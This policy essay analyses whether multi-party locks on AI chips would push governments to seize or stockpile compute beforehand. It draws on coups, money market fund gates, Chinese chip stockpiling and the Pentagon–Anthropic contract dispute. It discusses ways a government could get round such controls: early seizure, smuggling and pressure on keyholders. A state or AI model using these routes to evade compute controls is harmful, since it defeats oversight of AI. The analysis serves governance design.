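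There is strong evidence that the plot leaked. The flight ban came before the first troop movements, and plotters who wanted surprise were unlikely to have chosen a busy summer evening. They had already committed themselves, and once the authorities knew of the plot, waiting until 3 a.m. would probably have meant arrest.

The expected purge is a weaker explanation. The council's schedule was public, but much of the evidence that it prompted the coup comes from indictments and statements by detainees, some of whom later said that police had tortured them. Gülen denied any involvement. The government also had an interest in depicting the plotters as a single organisation about to lose its place in the army. The council met every year, and in some of those years officers had reason to fear dismissal but did not act. The deadline explains a coup in 2016 only if that year's purge looked much worse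 than earlier ones. It may well have, since the government had been in open conflict with Gülen's followers since late 2013.

The leak suggests that a leader deep in preparations has a reason to speed up on learning that inspectors have discovered them, even though the risk of detection may deter a leader who has not yet begun. Inspectors who discover an opened enclosure should therefore be able to stop the chips before they confront the government, or at least at the same time.

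### Seoul, December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol was already South Korea's president when he declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, which makes him the closest match for the president with six months left. De Bruin's research doesn't cover his case, because it examines military coups against rulers and leaves out power grabs by rulers themselves.

Yoon's opponents controlled the legislature. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, describes how he branded them "anti-state" forces that were obstructing his agenda and paralysing the government. The opposition planned to impeach the head of the state audit board and three prosecutors on 4 December. The following week, lawmakers were due to vote on budget cuts and vote again on a bill to appoint a special prosecutor to investigate Yoon's wife.

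None of these votes would have stopped him from declaring martial law later. He would still have commanded the army, and his term ran until May 2027. Opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats, eight short of the 200 needed to impeach him. They could have found eight defectors eventually, but there is little sign he expected this within days. Prosecutors have also alleged that he discussed emergency measures with senior security officials as early as March 2024. A long-running conflict, perhaps combined with fear for his wife, explains his decision better than a belief that he would soon lose the chance to act.

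South Korean courts have since ruled at length on what Yoon did and intended, but those rulings do little to explain why he chose that Tuesday. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that in April 2025 the Constitutional Court found the decree lacked legal grounds and broke the required procedures. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for offences that included violating cabinet members' right to deliberate. Yoon has also received a life sentence for rebellion, and his appeal is pending.

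The cabinet meeting that night provides some evidence of secrecy. The constitution requires the cabinet to discuss martial law before a president declares it, which makes the ministers rather like keyholders. Yoon called 11 of them to his office shortly before his broadcast. Several testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views. He called nine others too late or not at all.

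Investigators disagreed with Yoon about whether he had planned a proper meeting. A special counsel argued that he had first called only six ministers, then summoned more to reach the quorum when Prime Minister Han Duck-soo suggested it. Yoon testified that he had planned the meeting himself. Prosecutors charged him with perjury, but the Supreme Court confirmed his acquittal on 26 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026). The court held that suspicion was not enough to convict him, which leaves open what he had planned. A week earlier, it had overturned Han's conviction for helping to impose martial law, partly because prosecutors had not proved that Han knew of the plan beforehand.

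A leader who feared that someone would object or talk would probably give ministers late notice, so late notice does not show that he was racing against a vote. A president who wanted to avoid a compute lock could similarly give keyholders only a few minutes to approve an emergency request. An agreement could prevent this by setting a minimum review time, although that would make the chips harder to use in a real emergency.

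## Money market funds: a delay rule that sped up a run

The best-measured case of people rushing to beat a delay comes from an American rule that let some money market funds block withdrawals for up to two weeks. The regulator hoped the rule would calm panics, but it probably made one worse in March 2020. Investors are easier to study than plotters, who rarely leave a reliable account of why they acted on a particular day, because funds report daily how much money comes in and goes out.

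A money market fund collects cash from companies and households and lends it for short periods to governments, banks and businesses. Investors can withdraw on any working day, so they treat their shares almost like money in a bank. Government funds invest almost entirely in US government debt and loans backed by it. Prime funds also lend to banks and companies, which pays more, but those loans can be hard to sell in a crisis.

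A run begins when many investors withdraw at once because each fears being late. The fund pays the first of them from its cash, then has to sell loans quickly at low prices, and the investors who stayed bear the loss. In September 2008, one prime fund lost money on the debt of Lehman Brothers, a bank that had just failed. Investors withdrew more than $300 billion from prime funds within days, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had to intervene.

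The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the funds, approved new rules in July 2014 that took effect in October 2016. Each prime fund had to publish every day the share of its assets that it could turn into cash within a week, known as its weekly liquid assets. If that share fell below 30 per cent, the fund's board could charge a fee of up to 2 per cent on withdrawals and could also suspend withdrawals for up to ten working days, known as a gate. Prime funds for institutions, such as companies and pension funds, also had to let their share price move with the market instead of holding it at one dollar. Two of the five commissioners voted against the package. Commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to leave before a gate closed.

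### Why investors might leave before the gate closes

Three months before the vote, Cipriani, Martin and colleagues (2014) had modeled the same danger in *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs*. In their model, a few investors learn that a fund's loans have become risky, and they will find out a little later whether the loans have gone bad. If the fund cannot restrict withdrawals, these investors wait, because good news would earn them a return and they could still withdraw all their money after bad news.

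Suppose an investor with $100 in a fund hears a rumour that the fund's loans are bad and will learn next week whether it is true. There is an 80 per cent chance that the loans are sound, in which case staying earns $1. Without a gate, the investor can still withdraw $100 next week if the loans are bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 101 + 0.2 × 100, or $100.80, compared with $100 for leaving today.

A fund with a gate will close it after bad news as soon as its spare cash is gone. The investor might then have a 70 per cent chance of getting out in time. Otherwise the investor loses $20, partly on the loans and partly from having no cash when a bill falls due. After bad news the $100 is therefore worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80, or $94, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 101 + 0.2 × 94, or $99.60. The investor can get $100 by leaving today and so does, although the loans are no riskier than before. With these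 numbers, the investor will leave if the chance of bad news is above one in seven. The leader in the earlier window calculation also acted before the lock because the restriction made waiting less valuable without making immediate action any less attractive.

A fund could try to prevent this by promising never to use the gate, but investors would have little reason to believe it. Once loans have gone bad, closing the gate can be the best choice for investors as a group because it avoids a forced sale, so a fund that can close the gate will do so. Fees can have the same effect in the model. In a blog version of the paper, Cipriani and colleagues argued that the problem is general, because any measure severe enough to stop people running in a crisis also gives them a strong reason to run beforehand.

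The model assumes that few investors hear the early news, so a fund without a gate could pay them all in full. If most investors heard it, an ordinary run could start even without a gate.

Economists at the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the trade body for American investment funds, were unconvinced. In *“Preemptive Runs” and Money Market Fund Gates and Fees*, they replied that some hedge funds and European funds already had gates and had not suffered runs because of them. They also expected managers to work very hard to avoid closing a gate, which managers did, but these efforts turned out to be part of the problem.

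### The run of March 2020

When the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States and Europe, investors wanted cash. In the two weeks from 9 March 2020 they withdrew $96 billion from institutional prime funds, about 30 per cent of the funds' assets, according to *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021). Only one fund fell below the threshold, to 27 per cent, and no fund closed a gate or charged a fee. Any effect of the rule must therefore have come from what investors expected.

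In the month before the crisis, withdrawals had no clear connection with a fund's weekly liquid assets. Li and colleagues found that during the crisis, a fund whose share of these assets was 6.5 percentage points lower lost an extra 0.9 per cent of its total assets a day, about a third of the average daily loss. The reaction was stronger closer to the threshold. Among funds with a share below 40 per cent, a 6.5-point difference went with about 2 points of extra outflow a day, a third more than among funds above 50 per cent.

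Withdrawals also use up liquid assets, so a fund's low liquidity in mid-March could be a result of the run. Cipriani and La Spada (2020), in *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs*, avoided this problem by using each fund's average from the last quarter of 2019. An institutional fund that started 10 points lower lost an extra 1.1 per cent of its assets a day. Cipriani and La Spada put the total at about 20 points over the run, but the run lasted 15 working days, which at that daily rate gives 16 or 17. That is still large, since institutional prime funds as a group lost 31 per cent. The daily figure falls to 0.8 without two unusually liquid funds, and to 0.7 after allowing for how long each fund's loans had left to run. Both lower estimates are also less statistically certain.

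Retail funds, which serve households, lost about 10 per cent of their assets. Unlike withdrawals by institutions, these barely depended on a fund's weekly liquid assets. Retail funds lost 13 per cent if the same company also ran prime funds for institutions, and 2 per cent if it didn't. When institutions withdrew an extra 10 per cent in a day, households withdrew about 3 per cent more from the same company's funds over the next five days. Cipriani and La Spada think households took the institutions' departure as news about the loans, since the two kinds of fund often had the same managers and similar holdings. So a trigger that only professionals watch can still start a run that spreads to other investors.

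### The gate or the shortage of cash?

A fund with few liquid assets might frighten investors even without a gate, because it could run out of cash. Li and colleagues tested this explanation using another figure that funds had to publish, the share of assets they could turn into cash within a day. Investors worried only about cash should have watched this figure at least as closely as the one that gates depended on, but it had no detectable effect on withdrawals.

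Li and colleagues also looked at 2008, when institutional prime funds lost a similar share of their assets in about two weeks without any rule on gates. The link between liquid assets and withdrawals was about a seventh as strong in 2008, and it did not grow stronger as liquid assets neared 30 per cent. This comparison is less convincing than the first, because funds did not publish their weekly liquid assets in 2008 and the researchers had to reconstruct them. The link may have been weaker because investors could not see the figure.

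Cipriani and La Spada found another comparison in Europe, where some dollar money market funds may use gates and others may not. Both kinds serve institutions, and Liberty Street Economics' *Preemptive Runs and the Offshore U.S. Dollar Money Market Funds Industry* (2021) notes that they buy assets similar to those of American funds.

| Prime funds | Gates allowed | Share price | Minimum weekly liquid assets | Extra daily outflow, compared with European funds without gates |
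|---|---|---|---|---|
| European, without gates | No | Moves with the market | 15% | – |
| European, with gates | Yes | Fixed | 30% | 1.3 points |
| American institutional | Yes | Moves with the market | 30% | 2.2 points |

The funds required to hold the least cash lost the least to withdrawals, the opposite of what we would expect if investors had feared only a shortage of cash. A fixed share price can also encourage a run, because investors who leave early get the full price even if the fund's loans have lost value. But the American funds had no fixed price and still lost much more to withdrawals than the European funds without gates.

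However, only nine European funds had no gates, and figures for the liquid assets they actually held exist for just two. The nine may have kept far more cash than the law required. Cipriani also worked on both the prediction and its test, although Li and colleagues, who had no part in the 2014 paper, reached the same conclusion by other methods.

ICI also changed its mind. Its researchers reported in *Previous Reform Made Prime Funds Less Resilient This Time Around* that investors withdrew more heavily once a fund's weekly liquid assets dropped below 35 per cent. The industry had an interest in blaming the rule, but doing so contradicted ICI's earlier position.

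There is good evidence that the rule drove investors out of the funds closest to the threshold, and it probably made the whole run larger. It did not create the run, since investors had fled just as fast in 2008, before the rule existed. Both studies mainly compare funds with one another, so they don't show how much money would have stayed if no fund had been able to close a gate.

### Cash that managers would not use

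Managers also tried to keep liquid assets above 30 per cent. Using those assets to pay departing investors would have brought funds closer to the threshold, so some managers sold longer-term loans instead, in a market that had almost stopped trading. ICI called the last 30 per cent of a fund's assets "untouchable". The SEC had required funds to hold that cash for emergencies, but the threat of a gate discouraged them from using it during the run.

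The Federal Reserve ended the run by making it safer for investors to keep their money in the funds. On 18 March it announced that it would lend to banks so that they could buy loans from the funds, and the scheme opened on 23 March. Institutional prime funds lost another 11 per cent of their assets between those dates, perhaps because the Federal Reserve was still deciding which loans to accept. After the scheme opened, their daily flows improved by about 1.5 percentage points, and the funds with the fewest liquid assets recovered most. European dollar funds, which could not use the scheme, recovered more slowly.

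### What the regulator changed in 2023

The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) abolished temporary gates and ended the link between fees and weekly liquid assets. Funds must now hold at least 50 per cent of their assets in weekly liquid form, up from 30. Institutional prime funds must charge a fee on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5 per cent of their assets, though an SEC (2023) press release describes an exception for days when meeting the withdrawals costs almost nothing. A board can also charge a fee whenever it thinks this is best for the fund. A fund whose weekly liquid assets fall below 10 per cent can still suspend withdrawals permanently if its board has decided to close it.

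The SEC objected to the old threshold mainly because investors could look up the previous day's figure and judge whether the fund might cross the threshold soon. The new fee depends on how much many separate investors withdraw that day, which is harder to predict. Predicting it may be easier during a run, because heavy withdrawals on one day are often followed by more on the next. But a fee takes only part of an investor's money, and investors had told fund companies that they feared gates more.

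Some funds wanted to keep gates and let their boards decide when to close them, with no threshold. The SEC refused because it thought investors would still leave early if a gate was possible, and would be even less sure when one might close.

### From investors to governments

In a fund with a threshold, each withdrawal brings the gate closer and gives the remaining investors more reason to leave. A president facing a lock would not be racing other presidents to act first. But smaller groups do not always behave more calmly. According to an analysis published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), European funds that mostly served large investors lost 15 to 20 per cent of their assets in March 2020, while those with small investors lost less than 10 per cent or grew. Large investors have more at stake and watch more closely, as governments would.

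Relations between the holders may matter more than their number. American institutional prime funds that were open to the public lost about 30 per cent of their assets, while private ones lost about 6 per cent. Asset managers set up some of these private funds to hold cash from their other funds, so the investors had less reason to fear one another's withdrawals. States that pooled their chips under an agreement that any of them could leave would be more like investors in a public fund, because each departure would weaken the agreement and give the remaining states more reason to leave.

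The comparison is weakest for early seizure, because an investor can move to a government fund at the same company within a day and lose only a little interest. In the example, an investor who had to pay $2 to leave would do so only if the chance of bad news were above 43 per cent, and one who had to pay $6 or more would never leave early. Cipriani and La Spada found that ease of exit mattered in practice too. Where government funds made up 10 percentage points more of a company's range, its prime funds lost an extra 0.3 per cent of their assets a day. A president who sends soldiers into a data centre risks prison, so a run on a fund is weak evidence of how many presidents would do it.

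Buying ungoverned chips before a lock arrives is much closer to leaving a fund, since it is fairly cheap and may be perfectly legal. Investors did something similar when the SEC's rule took effect. In 2016 prime funds shrank by more than $1 trillion, and a similar amount went into government funds, which did not have to adopt gates. The gates do not explain the whole outflow, because the new floating share price also gave investors a reason to move. Most of this money left openly and without panic because an unrestricted alternative was available. If a lock covered only some chips, governments would probably shift their purchases to the others.

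Keyholders would have to judge whether a government was preparing to seize power, without a published figure like a fund's weekly liquid assets to show how close they were to refusing the next licence. The people drafting a lock might still want to add a numerical threshold, because it looks fair and leaves less room for abuse. Suppose an agreement cut licences from 30 days to one if inspectors recorded three security breaches. A government with two breaches on its record would then have a reason to seize the chips before an accident caused the third.

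Keeping such a rule secret would not help, just as hiding the threshold would not have helped the funds. It would be better to tie the restriction to something the government can avoid doing. In 2020, an investor could lose access to cash because of what other investors did, and the only sure protection was to withdraw first. A government that loses its licence only for deliberately opening a chip enclosure can protect itself by leaving the enclosures shut, but it has no such protection if the licence depends on how alarmed a foreign keyholder is.

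Emergency access to chips could also create a reserve that goes unused, like the funds' untouchable cash. Keyholders might let a government use a fixed number of chip-hours without approval, but review its licence once less than 30 per cent of them remained. A cautious ministry would probably avoid using the last 30 per cent, even during a flood or an epidemic. It might start looking for chips elsewhere while it still had plenty of hours left. Keyholders could avoid this by reviewing how the government had used its hours, regardless of how many remained.

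A promise of help may not calm people until they can see how it works, judging by the days between the Federal Reserve's announcement and the opening of its scheme. Keyholders who promise to decide on emergency requests within a day should therefore settle in advance which requests qualify, and practise granting them in quiet times. Otherwise a government might start breaking the lock while the keyholders are still working out how to open it.

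## How China and the United States reacted to limits on AI they wanted

Chinese companies have reacted to American export controls much as investors reacted to gates, by stocking up on chips and machines before each deadline. The US government met a limit in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its models. Neither dispute involved a multi-party lock or an illegitimate seizure of power using AI, so both are weak evidence about a president who might send soldiers into a data centre. They are better evidence about the less drastic and mostly legal steps a government takes first when someone else controls AI it wants: acquiring what it needs early, developing another source, or putting pressure on whoever controls it.

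### Buying before the deadline

On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department barred factories anywhere from using American technology to make chips designed by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, without a licence. Factories could still deliver chips already in production for another 120 days, until 14 September. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best chips, took no new orders from it but kept filling existing ones. Chinese customers' share of TSMC's revenue fell from 22 per cent in the third quarter of 2020 to 6 per cent in the fourth. Huawei had begun stocking up a year earlier, after Washington first restricted its purchases of American parts. Its inventories grew by 73 per cent during 2019, to 167 billion yuan, or about $24 billion.

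Buyers behaved similarly before later deadlines. In the table, the figures for Nvidia's chips come from the Financial Times, those for the Dutch machines from Bloomberg's analysis of Chinese customs data, and those for memory from Reuters.

| Goods | When the limit took effect | What Chinese buyers did beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's A800 and similar AI chips | October 2023, at once | Ordered about $5 billion worth by August 2023, four fifths of it for delivery in 2024 |
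| Advanced Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips | 1 January 2024 | Imported $1.1 billion worth of Dutch lithography machines in December 2023, nearly eleven times as much as a year before |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need | 31 December 2024 | Provided about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024 |

Companies can start stockpiling well before a government announces a rule. Chinese companies were buying extra memory from early in 2024 because they expected a rule that Washington did not publish until December. Giving buyers less time before a rule takes effect limits such purchases. The October 2023 rules gave companies 30 days, but within a week the US government told Nvidia that the ban on its main AI chips applied immediately, so most of the $5 billion order could no longer be delivered. The sudden change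 may also have taught Chinese buyers to act on rumours the next time.

Some of these purchases would have happened anyway. China's share of sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines, rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling orders from 2022 or earlier, which it could do because other customers had postponed theirs. The timing of the December imports fits the deadline more closely, though they too may have been old orders that ASML hurried to deliver.

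The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the ban, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C AI chips. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 chips in 2026. At that rate, the stock would last less than three years. SemiAnalysis later expected memory to become the main limit on Huawei's output as the stock ran down. Early buying therefore only gave Huawei time to find another source of memory.

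Chinese buyers acquired some chips secretly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million chip dies that ended up with Huawei, after intermediaries hid who the customer was. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. Barnett raised the possibility of stockpiling before an international ban. The Chinese purchases show that stockpiling happens before much narrower limits, although most of the buyers were companies that wanted to stay in business.

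### The alleged switch in Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20. Nvidia had designed this weaker chip to comply with American export rules. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Five days later Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, kill switch or spyware. It argued that a kill switch would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit.

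Beijing had real American proposals in mind. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and on 23 July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips. But the Act was about where chips are. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, a company could comply with a software update that times how long a chip takes to respond to a signal. A signal in optical cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 0.8 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 80 kilometres away. Isolated data centres could use physical audits instead. The company that exported the chips would keep the data and alert the government only if it found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

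The Fund says that the Act forbids kill switches. The sentence it quotes is weaker, since it only rules out reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function. A Chinese buyer could reasonably worry that a later Congress would go further, or that Washington would use location reports to decide whose software support to cut off. This is the commitment problem again, because today's American lawmakers can't bind their successors.

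The Act was still a proposal at the end of 2025. That December Nvidia said it was developing optional monitoring software for customers that could also show where their chips were. Interest in tracking has continued, and Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, reports that in November 2026 the Republican senator Pete Ricketts said Nvidia still had to answer for "unaccounted-for chips".

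### Fear of a lock, or industrial policy?

After raising its questions, Beijing pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government and national security work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November that state-funded data centres could no longer use foreign AI chips, and that those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any already installed.

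China was already moving in this direction, so these steps were not necessarily a reaction to a feared lock. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and a 2015 plan aimed to make 70 per cent of core components and materials at home by 2025. A third round of the fund, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes an official aim of "self-reliant and controllable" technology, which means depending less on foreigners without necessarily putting companies under state ownership.

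The timing is also evidence against the lock being the main cause. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of the H20, eight months before the Chip Security Act was introduced. In 2023, China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory from the American company Micron, although there was no proposal to put a lock in that memory.

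Export policy gave Chinese buyers a more obvious reason to distrust the H20 than the possibility of a hidden circuit. The US government had stopped sales of the chip in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and it could block future orders too. Also in July, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that this remark helped turn Chinese officials against the chip.

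Fear of a remote switch probably influenced when Beijing acted and how it justified itself. It may also explain why officials were strictest about government work, where a shutdown would do the most harm. In January 2026, after the United States had agreed to sell China the more powerful H200, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers were blocking the chip. But it then reported that Beijing had approved a large initial batch for its biggest technology companies. Beijing probably would not have let those companies depend on the chips if it had firmly believed that Nvidia could disable them.

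China's capacity to make alternatives to American chips is harder to measure. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated several times more, partly because of dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC. Both estimates were much smaller than the millions of chips Nvidia sold worldwide. If Chinese production keeps growing, locks on American chips will cover a smaller share of the world's compute. Barnett also points out that governments can now monitor new chips fairly easily because few factories make them, and that monitoring would become much harder if production spread.

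China also put pressure on the US government, which controlled the exports. On 9 October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that the electronics and defence industries need. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The rare earth controls were much more effective coercion than summoning Nvidia, which could not have changed American policy. This suggests that a government under a lock might put pressure on a foreign keyholder by restricting trade in goods unrelated to chips.

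### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon had accepted limits on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, before it objected to them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

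That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

Hegseth threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, barring it from working with the department or its affiliates or any other agency, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets a president make companies put national security work ahead of commercial orders. The threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the other as too important to do without. They were more consistent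 as bargaining tactics, since both made it harder for Anthropic to refuse.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, his under secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

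The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Its officials also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic argues that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. It did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

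The two restrictions are also relevant to power grabs, because a leader whose officers and intelligence analysts might disobey would have particular use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Nothing in the court's account suggests that anyone in the administration was planning a power grab, and a government can dislike a supplier's conditions for ordinary reasons. But a government that was planning one could make the same demand as an honest government, and a keyholder who received it would have to decide which it was dealing with.

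### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, could review the designation under one of them.

| Power | How the government used it | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Threatened on 24 February | Never used against Anthropic |
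| Orders of 27 February to agencies and contractors | Ended agencies' use of Claude and barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic | Blocked by the California court |
| Procurement law, section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Struck down in California on 27 August |
| Supply chain security law of 2018 | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit on 25 September; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

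In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic so broadly. She also thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. It had threatened to declare Anthropic essential days before calling it a risk, and it kept discussing how to use the company's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

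The D.C. Circuit disagreed by two votes to one, under a law that defines risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive if it might manipulate a product to deny its use. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI. It also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without first examining every use of Claude, a review that would have caused delay and uncertainty.

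Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deception and subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In a related argument to the court in October, 17 former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026) of DefenseScoop.

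The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon has had months to replace it. Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whoever made it. In October Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the military contractor Palantir, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's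 Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The Pentagon clearly found substitutes, though both men had reasons to make the change sound easy.

The Pentagon first tried to coerce Anthropic and then turned to other suppliers. It had less need to acquire AI early, because it already had working copies of Claude and gave itself six months to keep using them. Locked chips would be harder to replace than a model. Google, OpenAI and xAI could offer the Pentagon other models within months, while a government whose largest data centres were locked might wait years for new ones. That government would be more tempted to threaten to compel a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic before dropping the threat.

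### A switch that Anthropic did not have

Anthropic could not have turned Claude off. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or alter a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. The government first cited the danger of a backdoor, but it backed away from this claim during the case and cited a lack of trust instead.

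The D.C. Circuit answered that the Pentagon would need new versions of Anthropic's models, which the company shapes through training, because the department could not use models that stayed "trapped in amber". This resembles an operating licence that never quite expires, since an old model keeps working but falls further behind rivals' models every month. The company that trains its successor therefore still has some power over the user. The Pentagon can test each new version before using it, but tests may miss something.

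Washington and Beijing both worried about a remote shutdown, even though the supplier denied it could carry one out. The keyholders of a real lock could not deny having that ability, so they could only try to reassure the government about when they would refuse to sign.

In December 2025 Anthropic's leaders tried to offer flexibility by suggesting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Michael later cited this as evidence that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations. Keyholders who promise quick decisions on emergency requests could provoke the same complaint, because an outsider would still be making the decision. This is another reason to settle the exceptions in advance.

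The dispute also shows that a government can turn against a limit it once accepted. Anthropic's two restrictions predated the dispute, and by the autumn of 2025 the company was offering to loosen its other terms, but the Pentagon's policy had changed. In the same way, Parliament might install a lock under a president who welcomes it, and the next president might see it as an insult. The early seizure calculation assumes that the danger is greatest before the lock arrives, but a change of leader can revive the danger years later.

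Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation that followed its refusal, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). De Bruin's work on coups suggested choosing keyholders who would lose from a seizure of power. Keyholders also need to be able to afford to refuse, which a private auditor that earns most of its income from government contracts could not.

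### A wartime law and Nvidia's chief executive

The Defense Production Act came up again in November 2026, over who should run Nvidia. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal and returned on 23 November. On 25 November the Washington Post reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Act to pressure Nvidia's board to reinstate him.

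The Post relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks, according to Raw Story's *Hegseth's Pentagon floated stunning intervention to force ousted CEO's return* (2026). The Post noted that the Act offers no clear way to install a chief executive. An administration official told the newspaper the government could instead use the Act to make Nvidia shift production to military projects, which might reduce the company's profits. The Post could not establish whether the idea reached Trump or Vice President JD Vance, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not felt threatened.

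The Pentagon denies the report. According to Cook, an official told Newsweek that the conversations "never happened" and that Hegseth, Feinberg and Michael had made no such proposal. Trump said openly that he had been in touch with the board and had "convinced" it to bring Huang back. His administration feared that losing Huang would hurt the United States in its technology race with China. So the government clearly put pressure on Nvidia, but it is unclear whether anyone considered using the Act to do so.

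Nvidia was not limiting the government's use of AI, so the government was not reacting to a restriction. None of the three responses clearly appeared, although the alleged threat would have been a form of coercion. The episode matters because a chipmaker would be an obvious keyholder, and was one of the five in the president's case. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. A president who wanted a chipmaker's signature might not need to steal its cryptographic key, because threatening its commercial production or export licences could be enough. Courts might take months to decide whether the threat was legal. The three signatures in a quorum should therefore not all come from parties that the same government can pressure in this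 way.
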